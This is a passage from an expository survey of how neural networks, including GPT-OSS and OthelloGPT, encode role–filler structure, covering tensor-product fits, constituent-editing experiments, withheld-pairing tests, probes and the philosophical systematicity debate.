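- an ordinary transformer, whose decoder can use a separate vector for each letter
- a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can use only the vector at the first letter.

The bottleneck transformer was designed for this study because an ordinary transformer can avoid the binding problem in such simple tasks by keeping one letter in each vector. Ten copies of each network were trained on each task, and five role schemes were tried on every copy, for a total of 600 fits.

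With bidirectional roles, average reconstruction accuracy was above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3 per cent in the other, the bottleneck transformer on reversal. Bag-of-words roles always did badly on these tasks. The role–filler sum therefore also fits networks that are not recurrent, at least for short lists of arbitrary symbols.

Neighbour roles did worse than bidirectional roles in every combination, although there are 729 neighbour roles and only 21 bidirectional roles. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles often differ greatly in accuracy, although there are six of each. Both results are evidence against the idea that a scheme's accuracy depends only on how many adjustable vectors it has.

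Neighbour roles amount to a code for trigrams, so they should fit well if a network stores a list mainly as overlapping trigrams. They do not fit well, so these networks probably store letters by position. Some lists have identical neighbour codes, but McCoy and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because neighbour roles reached fairly high accuracy for one of the networks.

However, this was only a partial test of n-gram features. The role vectors had 20 entries, which is almost enough for 21 independent roles but far too few for 729. The tasks also required positions and did not reward learning which letters tend to occur together. Training a language model strongly rewards learning such patterns. In the command network of Soulos and colleagues, neighbour roles fitted better than positions, though neither fitted well.

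### Full stops in seven language models

A language model has no separate decoder that must rely on one vector, so McCoy and colleagues trained one to test the vector at a full stop. This decoder, a new six-layer transformer, was trained to reconstruct the preceding text from that vector alone. They then fitted the formula to the language model's vectors and gave the vectors it produced to the same decoder. They did this at five depths in each of seven models, including Llama-3.1-8b, Gemma-3-27b and GPT-OSS-20b. Before fitting, they rescaled every entry of the vectors to the same spread, because a few entries can vary enormously but have little effect on a model's behaviour.

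The texts were of three kinds:

| Text | Example | Decoder's accuracy on the original vectors | Best role scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of 3 to 5 nouns | lion, trouble, kindness | usually above 85% | bidirectional |
| Simple sentence | The spy helped the poet. | 100% | subject, verb, object |
| Complex sentence | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer. | usually above 50% | bidirectional |

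The decoder had to reproduce every word in the right order, so even 50 per cent accuracy means that the full stop's vector encodes much of the sentence. For simple sentences, the fitted vectors also gave 100 per cent accuracy. For lists, the 12 bidirectional roles were about as accurate as the original vectors and clearly more accurate than 301 predecessor roles, although the predecessor roles also contained enough information to identify every list. This is better evidence than the letter experiments that position matters more than neighbouring words in these vectors, though again only for arbitrary lists.

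For complex sentences, the researchers compared bidirectional roles with syntactic ones, such as "adjective of the subject of the main verb". Bidirectional roles did much better. This may have been because the decoder had to write out the words in order, so the researchers trained new decoders to produce a grammatical analysis instead, but bidirectional roles still did better. The full stop seems to hold mainly word order, from which a decoder can work out the syntax.

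The decoder also reconstructed sentences more accurately from the fitted vectors than from the originals. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71 per cent of complex sentences from the model's own vectors and 96 per cent from the bidirectional fit, although it was not trained on fitted vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors follow the role–filler formula imperfectly. They argue that the decoder learns to rely on this structure, and that the fitted vectors have a cleaner version of it. They connect this to Smolensky's view that networks approach symbol systems in the limit without exactly becoming them.

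This explanation is plausible, but the 96 per cent figure doesn't measure what the model's vector contains, because the researcher supplies the formula with every word and its position. If information about an adjective is partly missing from the model's vector, the vector built from the formula still includes it. The result shows that the decoder depends on directions that the formula can reproduce, but the rest of the model's vector is not necessarily noise. McCoy and colleagues think that departures from the formula may help models handle the less systematic parts of language.

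Zhang and McCoy give an idea of how large the departures can be. They fitted the formula to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" in three language models. It explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in the vectors at the full stop for every model, and more than 90 per cent for three models designed to represent whole sentences. Only the subject, verb and object varied, so these three words determined each vector. Any variation that a sum of separate word contributions cannot explain must come from combinations of words, such as a particular subject with a particular verb. Some of the unexplained variation may therefore consist of conjunctive features like those in a token product, though some may be due to an imperfect fit.

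### Replacing the input vectors of GPT-OSS

The experiments with full stops do not show that a language model uses the structure, because the decoder was a separate network. McCoy and colleagues therefore also let GPT-OSS act as its own decoder. They gave it six kinds of problem:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms with four possible conclusions
- short programs that change a list of letters
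- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a sentence from past to present tense
- turning a statement into a yes-or-no question.

The instructions and worked examples were the same for every problem of a given type, so the researchers left GPT-OSS's own vectors for them in place. In the problem itself, they replaced every token's vector at all 25 layers with a fitted vector. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer using these replacements.

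The most successful role schemes were specific to the task. They treat each token's vector as a sum of that token and all earlier ones. Each role combines the place of the earlier token with that of the current one. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" includes "spy" in the role "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". The model can therefore represent "spy" differently at the verb and at the object.

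With these roles, GPT-OSS did almost as well as with its own vectors on all six tasks. The largest loss was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Its original accuracy was 76 per cent on syllogisms, 94 per cent on passive sentences and above 96 per cent on the rest. Because only correct answers were counted, we can't tell whether the model still made the same mistakes. This matters most for syllogisms, where it was wrong most often.

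The task-specific roles gave higher accuracy than bidirectional roles on every task, but they were usually more numerous (185 against 94 in arithmetic, and 3,771 against 1,329 for programs). McCoy and colleagues respond that the task-specific roles also did better on syllogisms, where they were fewer (1,772 against 1,956). For programs, a simpler task-specific scheme with 99 roles, in which each vector contains only its own token, did slightly better than the 1,329 bidirectional roles. On the three grammatical tasks, the bidirectional roles were only slightly worse, so the accuracy figures alone are weak evidence that GPT-OSS represents syntax on these tasks.

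The arithmetic result suggests that GPT-OSS can multiply while it writes the answer, by reading the digits from the replaced vectors. The formula adds a separate contribution for each token, and although the roles take account of minus signs and operators, no term depends on two digits together. The replaced vectors therefore have no general way to store the product of 6 and 3, yet the model still solves nearly all the problems. Its own vectors may also contain intermediate results, as Russin and colleagues found in smaller networks, but the model can mostly do without those results.

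### What a good fit leaves open

A formula with richer roles can fit a network that uses simpler roles, as bidirectional roles can reproduce left-to-right ones. In the extreme case, the filler and role vectors are one-hot, and the formula is only a list of filler–role pairs, such as "C in third place", each with its own arbitrary vector as a column of W.

McCoy and colleagues confirmed this danger by building a network whose encoder adds up unrelated random vectors, one for each pairing of a letter with a position. The formula fitted this network well too, so good reconstruction cannot show that a network combines fillers with roles systematically. Only the test on new pairings can show that. When it comes to which roles a network uses, they reply that their aim was to find out whether any role–filler sum fits. Finding the simplest one would mean removing parts of a successful formula until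 its accuracy fell, which they leave for later work.

Even with a fixed role scheme, the filler and role vectors are not unique. The table compares the earlier code for letter pairs with a second fit.

| | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Role "first" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Role "second" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| W | rows (2, 1) and (1, −1) | rows (1, 1) and (2, −1) |
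| b | (5, 0) | (8, 0) |

In the first fit, CA has the table (3, 1), which W and b turn into (12, 2). In the second, its table is 2 × (1, 1) + 0 × (0, 1) = (2, 2). Multiplying by the new W gives (4, 2), and adding the new b gives (12, 2) again. The two fits agree on all nine pairs of letters, so no experiment on the network could distinguish them. But the roles are perpendicular in the first and 45 degrees apart in the second, which also makes A look like the absence of a letter.

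In general, we can multiply all the filler vectors by one invertible matrix and all the role vectors by another, and adjust W to undo both changes. We therefore can't conclude from the fitted vectors alone that a network treats two roles as similar. The effect of changing the input doesn't depend on which matrices we choose. Replacing A with C in first place moves the hidden vector by (4, 2) in both fits, and researchers can use such differences to edit a network. McCoy and colleagues allow the freedom in W deliberately, and compare it to measuring height in metres or feet, where the numbers differ but the height is the same.

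The fit also leaves open how the network binds a filler to its role. Like holographic codes, the other main binding schemes are linear functions of the tensor product, so W can turn the formula into any of them. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues tried some of these alternatives on a network that reversed lists:

| Binding operation | Entries per vector | Adjustable numbers | Right-to-left roles | Bidirectional roles |
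|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor product | 20 | 24,000 | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Entry-by-entry product | 60 | 4,600 | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Circular convolution | 60 | 4,600 | 96.4% | 6.6% |

The entry-by-entry product did almost as well as the full tensor product with a fifth as many numbers. The poor result for convolution with bidirectional roles may come from difficulty in fitting, since the same operation worked with right-to-left roles. McCoy and colleagues reply that their hypothesis concerns the whole family of codes in which networks bind roles to fillers by multiplying and combine the bound pairs by adding. They also don't claim that a network computes tensor products. The formula describes the finished vectors, not how attention and the other layers produce them.

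Finally, the researcher has to supply the fillers and, in most of these experiments, the roles. The names that make the formula readable, such as "subject" or "third from the end", come from the person who fits it. McCoy and colleagues wanted to study how networks represent structure, so they deliberately used tasks where it was fairly clear which structure a network would need. A short program could solve each task perfectly. Ordinary text also depends on idiom, tone and what readers already know, and it is not obvious which fillers and roles would describe them. McCoy and colleagues expect that analysing such text will require methods that learn the roles, like that of Soulos and colleagues. People would then have to work out what the learned roles mean.

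## Editing the parts and testing new pairings

A formula can reproduce a network's vectors even if the parts it names don't affect what the network does. Some philosophers have argued that the parts of a role–filler sum cannot affect anything. *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (Fodor and McLaughlin 1991, first published in 1990) presents Smolensky with a dilemma. If neural networks cannot explain systematicity, they are not an adequate basis for a theory of the mind. If they explain it through processes that respond to the parts of a representation, they merely implement a classical symbol system.

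### Can parts that are not "there" have effects?

Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997) quotes the definition behind the objection, that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". Producing the whole must physically produce the part, just as anyone who writes "dogs chase cats" also writes "dogs". But the earlier tensor-product code for this sentence, with rows (3, 5, 3) and (2, 1, 1), has no column equal to dogs = (1, 2) or chase = (2, 0). Its third column equals cats = (3, 1), but only because of our choice of role vectors. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that it would be "a miracle" if the vector's effects depended on its constituents, because the constituents are not "there".

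They also objected that a vector has no unique decomposition, since (3, 2) is dogs + chase but also the sum of infinitely many other pairs. Their other objection was that a network that can represent "John loves Mary" need not be able to represent "Mary loves John". A designer can build in that dependence, but could equally make the first sentence depend on an unrelated one. Hadley pointed out that if the argument is correct, probably no existing network design meets the challenge.

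Smolensky describes the same state at two levels. At the lower level it is a pattern of activity across many units, and at the higher level it is a set of fillers bound to roles. The algebra explains how the bound pairs can have effects without having units to themselves. For any linear operation L,

L(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) = Σ L(fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ),

so each pair makes its own contribution to the result. The matrix that turned "dogs chase cats" into "cats chase dogs" worked in this way, without first extracting any word.

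However, the equation holds for every way of splitting the vector into a sum, so it does not show that the words are the parts that matter. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that symbol systems have the same problem. We could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a symbol processor cuts it at the spaces only because someone built it to. A network built to bind and unbind in Smolensky's way likewise determines which parts count. It also guarantees systematicity, because the operations that encode "Jack loves Jill" can also encode "Jill loves Jack".

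This is a good defence of a network designed for binding, but nobody designed GPT-OSS that way. For a trained network, we need evidence about which parts its later layers respond to. Aydede describes an early experiment in which David Chalmers used a learned compression, instead of tensor products, to turn each sentence into a single vector. He compressed 125 active sentences, made from five names and five verbs, and their passive forms. A second network learned to convert the vectors of 70 active sentences into those of their passives, then converted the other 55 correctly without extracting any words along the way. The 70 training sentences almost certainly included every name in both positions, so the test covered new sentences but probably no new pairings.

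An experiment can settle the causal part of the dispute for a particular network. If we change one bound pair in the vector and the network behaves as if the word in that pair had changed, then the pair has causal effects. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues take this general approach in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). They want interpretability research to provide intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a model's low-level workings. Even with such effects, the pair would not be a classical constituent, because Fodor and McLaughlin's definition requires physical presence.

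### Subtracting one pair and adding another

Soulos and colleagues introduced the edit under the name "constituent surgery". It starts from the network's own vector h, subtracts the fitted contribution of one bound pair, and adds that of another:

h′ = h − W(f_old ⊗ r) + W(f_new ⊗ r).

The constant b does not appear because it is the same before and after. To move a filler instead of replacing it, we keep f and change r.

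For example, let A, B, C and D be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let the roles "first", "second" and "third" be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let W have the rows (1, 1, 2), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), and let b = (1, 0, −2). The formula then gives (9, 9, 5) for the list C A B. Suppose the network's own vector is (9.1, 8.9, 5) and we want to change B to D.

The third column of W is (2, 1, 1), so B in third place contributes twice this, (4, 2, 2), and D contributes (8, 4, 4). The edit gives

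(9.1, 8.9, 5) − (4, 2, 2) + (8, 4, 4) = (13.1, 10.9, 7).

The formula gives the vector (13, 11, 7) for C A D. Replacing the single letter B with D has changed all three entries. If the network reverses lists, it should now write D A C instead of B A C.

The small discrepancy, (0.1, −0.1, 0), remains after the edit. In general, if h is the formula's vector plus a remainder e, the edited vector is the formula's vector for the new list plus the same e. The network's own vector for the new list might have a different remainder. An edit can therefore fail because of what the formula leaves out, even if the formula represents the pair correctly.

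Activation patching copies replacement vectors from the network's run on another input, whereas this edit computes them from the formula. The researchers fitted the formula only to reproduce vectors, so a successful edit confirms a prediction that the formula was not trained to satisfy.

### Edits to trained networks

McCoy and colleagues first edited vectors in the small networks that copy, reverse or interleave letters. They left out the ordinary transformers, where each vector holds a single letter, so an edit would replace the whole vector. In the other three kinds of network, accuracy was near-perfect over 1,000 edits per test. They then edited the vectors at full stops in the seven language models, replacing one word in a list or a two-clause sentence. These edits worked almost as often as the decoder was right about unedited vectors.

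GPT-OSS provides stronger evidence, because it generates the answer from its own edited vectors, without a separate decoder. McCoy and colleagues tested 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, across arithmetic, syllogisms, programs and three grammatical tasks. On average, 90.3 per cent of the edits succeeded. The table gives ten of the results.

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| **Changing a filler** | |
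| A number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| An element of a list in a program | 99% |
| How many times a program repeats a list | 100% |
| Which function a program calls | 95% |
| Which list it applies the function to | 96% |
| **Changing a role** | |
| Exchanging two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Moving a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| Moving an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
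| Moving a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| Moving a relative clause | 95.8% |

In the arithmetic problem −2 + 3 × −4, changing the 3 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", moving "polite" should make GPT-OSS respond as if the economists, not the tourists, were polite. Moving a relative clause can also require the model to change a verb from singular to plural, even though no edit changes the verb directly.

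These ten results average 96 per cent. If they cover ten of the 31 types, the other 21 must average about 87 per cent, so the table shows somewhat better results than the full set.

An edit to GPT-OSS involves many vectors because, in the fitted formula, each token's vector also contains all the earlier tokens. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", McCoy and colleagues edit the vectors at "spy", "helped", "the", "poet" and the full stop. At "helped", for example, they subtract "spy" in the role "subject noun, as represented at the verb" and add "astronaut" in the same role. Across 25 layers, they edit at least 125 vectors.

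They then repeated the edits at the target token alone. Changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role succeeded much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mainly at the word's own token and to spread information about its place in the sentence over many tokens. Someone who inspected only the vector at "polite" could probably find the word there, but could not reliably move it to another part of the sentence by changing that vector.

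GPT-OSS has no position vectors that an edit could simply overwrite. It takes account of position inside the attention computation, so any position information in its hidden vectors is something it learned to put there. But that information could still be about word order instead of grammar, and the reconstruction scores had left this open. McCoy and colleagues therefore compared pairs of edits such as these:

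- "The dancer behind the *popular* tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the *popular* librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the *popular* tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the *popular* librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but one moves it out of the phrase describing the subject and the other moves it into a phrase describing the object. If only word order mattered, the vectors for one edit should also work on the other sentence.

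Edits succeeded in 94 to 100 per cent of cases with the matching sentence, but mostly failed with the wrong one. Success with the wrong sentence was 0 to 7 per cent for prepositional phrases and 0 to 61 per cent for relative clauses, so word order may account for part of the effect in relative clauses. These results are much better evidence of grammatical roles than the small differences in reconstruction accuracy.

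For these tasks, the effects of the whole vector do depend on its bound pairs. But a network that only had a separate vector for each pair, unrelated to the others, could also pass this test.

### Withholding pairings from the fit

To rule out such a list, McCoy and colleagues refitted the formula on data without certain pairs and tested it on inputs that contained them. In the fitting data for the letter experiments, A never came first, B never came second, and so on up to F in sixth place, with similar gaps counting from the right. The networks themselves had been trained on all these pairs.

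In the example with C A B, each letter's vector is a single number, and D's number is twice B's, so D contributes twice as much as B in every place. Someone who had never seen D in third place could learn this ratio from the other places, then double B's third-place contribution of (4, 2, 2) to get D's, (8, 4, 4). If the network stored an unrelated vector for each pair of letter and place, B's contribution couldn't be used to predict D's.

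The same reasoning works for longer filler vectors if they have fewer entries than there are fillers. D's vector is then normally a weighted sum of the other letters' vectors, and the same weights give D's contribution in any place. But if the formula has an entry for every filler and every role, it can become a list of separate filler-role pairs. This was a risk for the lists of nouns, where the filler vectors had 300 entries for 300 nouns.

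McCoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the fit. If the filler vectors are the columns of a matrix F and the role vectors the columns of R, the quantity to minimize is

mean squared error + λ (sum of the lengths of the rows of F and R).

A row contains one entry from every filler vector or every role vector. The penalty pushes whole rows to zero, so the formula uses only the necessary entries. Some of the withheld pairs were used to choose λ, and others were used to test the result.

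In three language models, with five withheld pairs in each input, reconstruction accuracy at full stops was 0 per cent without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. A formula can therefore fit familiar inputs well and be useless for new pairings, even when a better formula exists for the same vectors. A formula meant to predict new pairings needs to be tested on them.

As a baseline, McCoy and colleagues calculated the best accuracy possible without systematic binding. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and A, C and D are in positions where they never appeared in the data used for the fit. At best, we can place M, Q and W correctly and guess the order of A, C and D in the three gaps. There are 3! = 6 possible orders, so the guess is right one time in six. For n unseen pairs the baseline is 1/n!, which is 50 per cent for two pairs, 17 per cent for three and 4 per cent for four. For one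 pair it is 100 per cent, because the only remaining letter must go in the only gap, so only inputs with more than one unseen pair provide evidence of binding.

They checked the method on their artificial network, which assigns an unrelated random vector to each pair, and on another that computes true role–filler sums. On withheld pairs, the formula failed completely for the first network but still worked for the second.

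In trained networks, the formula usually passed. It did well above the baseline in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and letter task, though in some the results varied widely between copies of a network. It also passed for full stops in all seven language models, except in the first layer of some. In GPT-OSS it passed for five of the six tasks. These results support the role–filler sum and count against the view that the networks store every pair separately. However, the sentences mostly followed rigid templates, so that a word withheld as the subject would not appear in the same place in the sentence under another grammatical role.

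The ordinary transformer that interleaves letters was one exception. Its failure is puzzling because the formula had scored 100 per cent for this network on the withheld pairs used to choose λ. Perhaps the network has regular codes for some letters and places but not for others.

The other exception was arithmetic in GPT-OSS, which passed the editing test but not the test on new pairings. Edits to numbers succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time when the formula had seen the pairs. To test new pairings, the researchers withheld 1, 2 and 3 from the first number, 4, 5 and 6 from the second, and 7, 8 and 9 from the third. Even with the penalty, accuracy on two withheld pairs in the tuning data was only 43 per cent, below the baseline. With only ten digits, there may be too few examples to determine a general code, or the model may represent a digit differently when it has to multiply it. McCoy and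 colleagues note that noise can also cause such failures, so this result does not prove that binding is absent.

### Regular codes without regular behaviour

Many experiments have found that networks often don't handle new combinations of words and roles well, though we might expect them to if they bind words to roles systematically. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen in which networks learned to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. When "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it appeared as an object.

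The two findings are compatible because the pairs were withheld only from the formula. The network's training had included "scientist" as a subject many times, which could have brought the code for that pair into line with the others. Training may not have done this for a pair that never appeared in it.

McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector in a table. Researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". Later work has questioned such results, but the argument only requires that they be possible. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. The regularity comes from training on all four words, and the table has no rule for computing the fourth vector from the other three.

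A transformer is more complicated than a table, and McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the same explanation applies. In the letter example, a network trained without D in third place might give it a contribution of (1, 7, 0) instead of (8, 4, 4). The formula would then be more systematic than the network it describes. We could check this with the constituent edit, by inserting the formula's code for the unfamiliar pair and seeing whether the later layers use it correctly. If they do, the fault lies in how the network encodes new pairs, and if they don't, the later layers have also failed to learn the general pattern.

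Because of this gap, part of Fodor and McLaughlin's third objection still stands. Smolensky's design guarantees systematicity, but an ordinary network has to learn it, and may learn it only for the combinations in its training data. The test on withheld pairs therefore checks whether a network's codes are systematic, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking about its abilities.

### Are networks approximately symbolic?

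McCoy and colleagues distinguish three views of how networks relate to symbols. Eliminativists think theories of the mind don't need symbols, which are at best a rough description of what networks do. Implementationalists think a network can behave like a symbol system only by being one underneath. McCoy and colleagues favour a position in between, which they call limitivism and trace to Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). In this view, networks only approach symbol systems in some limit. They do not commit to a particular limit, which might be unlimited training, unlimited size or the absence of noise.

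Their evidence is that the symbolic description works well but not perfectly. 90 per cent of the edits succeeded, which suggests that GPT-OSS uses the bound pairs, but the other 10 per cent failed, so it is not an exact symbol system. They also cite a result at the full stops, where a decoder reconstructed sentences better from the formula's vectors than from the model's own.

The failed edits are weaker evidence for this view than the successful ones. An edit can fail because the network is only approximately symbolic, but it can also fail because the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the vectors imperfectly. GPT-OSS also makes ordinary mistakes, especially on syllogisms. A better formula might raise the success rate to 99 per cent without any change in the network.

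An implementationalist can therefore reply that the errors are like faults in a computer's hardware, which do not stop the computer from running a program. Guarini's definition makes this reply harder to defend. He counts a network as implementing a symbol system only if the symbolic description gives a complete and precise account of how the system develops over time. He argues that some networks are "split-level", meaning that even with flawless hardware, only a description of the individual units is complete. The experiments on GPT-OSS do not provide a complete symbolic account, but they do not rule one out either, because McCoy and colleagues studied the model's representations and not the steps by which it processes them.

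Aydede would classify the same results differently. He holds that a system has a language of thought if its representations combine systematically and its processes respond to their structure, however the system achieves this. As an analogy, he mentions Gödel numbering, which encodes a logical formula as a single number. The digits of that number need not contain the codes of the formula's parts, but a fixed procedure recovers every part. By this standard, the edits and withheld pairs are evidence that GPT-OSS has something like a language of thought for these tasks. Guarini concludes the opposite about tensor products, because he accepts the requirement that constituents be physically present. The two disagree mainly about what to call such a system, and further experiments would not settle that. Fodor and McLaughlin were not persuaded either, and both replied to Smolensky again, McLaughlin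 (1997) in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* and Fodor (1997) in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*.

The eliminativist's case is stronger than it first appears from the results, because these experiments used tasks that a short program could solve, and a symbolic description is most likely to work on such tasks. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks outperform all known symbolic programs on most natural-language tasks. If networks do better partly because their vectors depart from the formula, those departures would matter most in ordinary text. Nobody has yet replaced a model's vectors with role–filler sums on ordinary text and measured how much worse it performs.

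## Reading roles and fillers with probes

Fitting a role–filler sum is a demanding way to test for role–filler structure, because the sum must predict every entry of the hidden vector from the words and their roles. Researchers more often use a linear probe, which predicts one property, such as the subject of the sentence, from the hidden vector.

A readout can succeed even when the formula leaves much of the vector unexplained, because the readout doesn't have to use the unexplained part. In OLMo-2-13B, one of the language models that Zhang and McCoy studied, their formula explained only 64 per cent of the variation between the vectors at full stops, but readouts trained on the same vectors identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy.

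Separate readouts also don't show how the codes for different facts are related. Readouts for "the subject is 'actor'" and "the object is 'actor'" would work just as well if the two facts had unrelated codes. To look for parts that the codes share, we can force many readouts to use the same small set of role and filler vectors.

### A probe for Othello boards

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe of this kind for OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from 20 million Othello game records. Nanda and colleagues could read the squares in this model as "mine" or "yours". With "empty" as a third label, reading all 64 squares takes 192 separate weight vectors of 512 entries each, or 98,304 weights in total.

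Lee and colleagues treat the squares as roles and the three labels, which they call colours, as fillers. Their probe has three steps:

1. A learned linear map M turns the hidden vector h into a table B, with a row for each entry of a role vector and a column for each entry of a filler vector.
2. The score for colour c on square s is rₛᵀ B f_c, which is the sum of rₛ[i] B[i, j] f_c[j] over all i and j.
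3. The colour with the highest score is the prediction for that square.

Training adjusts M, the 64 role vectors and the three filler vectors together.

For example, a board with two squares could have the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the filler vectors mine = (1, 1), yours = (1, −1) and empty = (−1, 0). If the first square is mine and the second is empty, the role–filler sum has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The first role vector selects the row (1, 1), whose dot products with mine, yours and empty are 2, 0 and −1, so "mine" scores highest. The second role vector selects the row (−1, 0), whose dot products are −1, −1 and 1, so "empty" scores highest.

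This score is a linear readout of h, even though it multiplies a role vector by a filler vector. For a given square and colour, the products rₛ[i] f_c[j] are fixed numbers, so we can combine them with M into one weight vector. The probe is therefore a set of 192 linear readouts that share role vectors, filler vectors and M. Separate readouts could detect anything this probe detects, but the probe can show that sharing these parts loses little accuracy.

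With 52 entries in each role vector and two in each filler vector, the probe was right about 99 per cent of the squares at the seventh layer, the same as the separate readouts. It has

64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582

adjustable numbers, or 58 per cent as many.

### How much the probe compresses

This comparison overstates the saving. The prediction for a square depends only on the differences between its three scores, so two weight vectors per square are enough, or 128 for the board, with 65,536 weights in total. The probe computes all its scores from the 52 × 2 = 104 entries of B, so it reduces 128 directions to 104, a saving of less than a fifth.

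Lee and colleagues varied the two dimensions and found that the probe needed at least two entries per filler. This follows from having three colours, so it isn't evidence of anything specific to OthelloGPT. With one entry, each square would have a single number t, and each colour's score would be t times a fixed number for that colour. The colour with the largest fixed number scores highest when t is positive, and the colour with the smallest scores highest when t is negative, so the probe could never pick the middle colour.

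With 64 entries per role, each square can have its own entry. The table B then only has to list two numbers for each square, and the probe can reproduce the separate readouts. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by computing the 192 weight vectors implied by the full-size probe and finding that they pointed in almost the same directions as the separately trained ones. They also tried a version that gives each square a row vector and a column vector, but with eight entries in each, it is also full-size (8 × 8 = 64). Evidence of shared structure therefore has to come from the smaller probes.

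The probe may succeed because the separate readouts are easy to compress by any method. To check this, Lee and colleagues truncated the matrix of separate readouts by singular value decomposition. With 80 components, which take about as many parameters as the probe, accuracy was only 85 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent took 120 components. This favours the role–filler form, but the comparison is uneven because truncation minimizes the squared error in the weights, whereas the probe was trained directly to predict colours. Low-rank readouts trained to predict colours would be a fairer comparison.

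Another control casts more doubt on probe accuracy as evidence of tensor-product structure. Lee and colleagues made artificial codes by giving each pair of a square and a colour its own random vector, then adding up the 64 vectors for each board. Even pairs with the same square or colour had unrelated vectors, yet a role–filler probe still reached 99 per cent accuracy.

The learned role vectors are better evidence. In the probe trained on OthelloGPT, about 60 per cent of the nearest neighbours of a square's role vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their role vectors were, compared with 24 per cent in the probe trained on random codes. As in other role–filler fits, the fit does not uniquely determine these similarities. But both probes had the same design and were trained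 on the same boards, so the difference probably comes from OthelloGPT's vectors.

Lee and colleagues also used the probe to edit the board. To change the colour of a square, they computed the change in the table, rₛ ⊗ (f_new − f_old), converted it into a change in the hidden vector with an approximate inverse of M, and added that at every layer. In 1,000 test positions, OthelloGPT then predicted almost exactly the moves legal on the altered board, even after edits to several squares. However, edits based on the separate readouts worked about equally well, and the researchers tried a range of edit strengths for each position, which made success easier. The edits confirm that the board information controls the predicted moves, but they aren't evidence that the role–filler description is better than the separate readouts. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT itself stores the board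 as a tensor product.

### Deriving standard tools from one formula

Zhang and McCoy start from the other end. They fit the role–filler formula to whole vectors, then derive readouts and other common research tools from it. For a linear readout, let t be the table T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ written as one long list, column by column, so that h = Wt + b. The derivation has three steps:

1. Undo the mixing. With the damped inverse W⁺, t ≈ W⁺(h − b).
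2. Unbind role j. We know that T uⱼ = fⱼ, where uⱼ is the unbinding vector. This operation multiplies each column of the table by one entry of uⱼ and adds the results, so we can write it as a matrix Uⱼ that acts on the long list. Hence fⱼ ≈ Uⱼ W⁺(h − b).
3. Compare the result with the vocabulary. If F is the matrix whose rows are the filler vectors, the scores of all fillers are F fⱼ.

Together, these steps give

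scores ≈ (F Uⱼ W⁺) h − F Uⱼ W⁺ b.

This is a linear readout with the weights F Uⱼ W⁺ and the constant −F Uⱼ W⁺ b. ∎

The filler vectors in F should have equal lengths, or a long vector can score higher than the correct one. With the earlier word vectors, chase = (2, 0) has a dot product of 4 with itself but 6 with cats = (3, 1).

The table compares the accuracy of derived and trained readouts, in per cent. The recurrent networks reversed lists of six numbers, and the last two models are designed to represent whole sentences.

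| Network | What to read | Trained readout | Derived readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | first number | 100 | 98.7 |
| GRU | first number | 58.7 | 57.3 |
| GRU | last number | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM | first number | 65.9 | 75.6 |
| ModernBERT | subject | 99.3 | 89.6 |
| EmbeddingGemma | subject | 99.8 | 100 |

The derived readouts are usually almost as good, and they tend to fail in the same places as the trained ones.

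Analogies follow from the formula even more directly. If two sentences differ only in their subject, all the other terms cancel, and their vectors differ by W((f_new − f_old) ⊗ subject), whatever the verb and object are. We can therefore add this difference to the vector of another sentence with the old subject to replace it with the new one. With the recurrent networks' own vectors, the result was closest to the vector for the correct list 99.2 per cent of the time. Differences computed from the formula did at least as well.

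Zhang and McCoy derived a sparse autoencoder with 159 features, one for each word in each role. Across six models, the average chance that a feature was more active on a sentence with its word–role pair than on one without it ranged from 95 to almost 100 per cent. The autoencoder also reproduced 98 per cent of the variation in OLMo's vectors, although the formula behind it explained only 64 per cent. The autoencoder can do better because it receives the vector itself and can adjust the strength of every feature, while the formula receives only three words. Good reconstruction is therefore much weaker evidence that a vector consists of the named parts when it comes from an autoencoder than when it comes from the formula.

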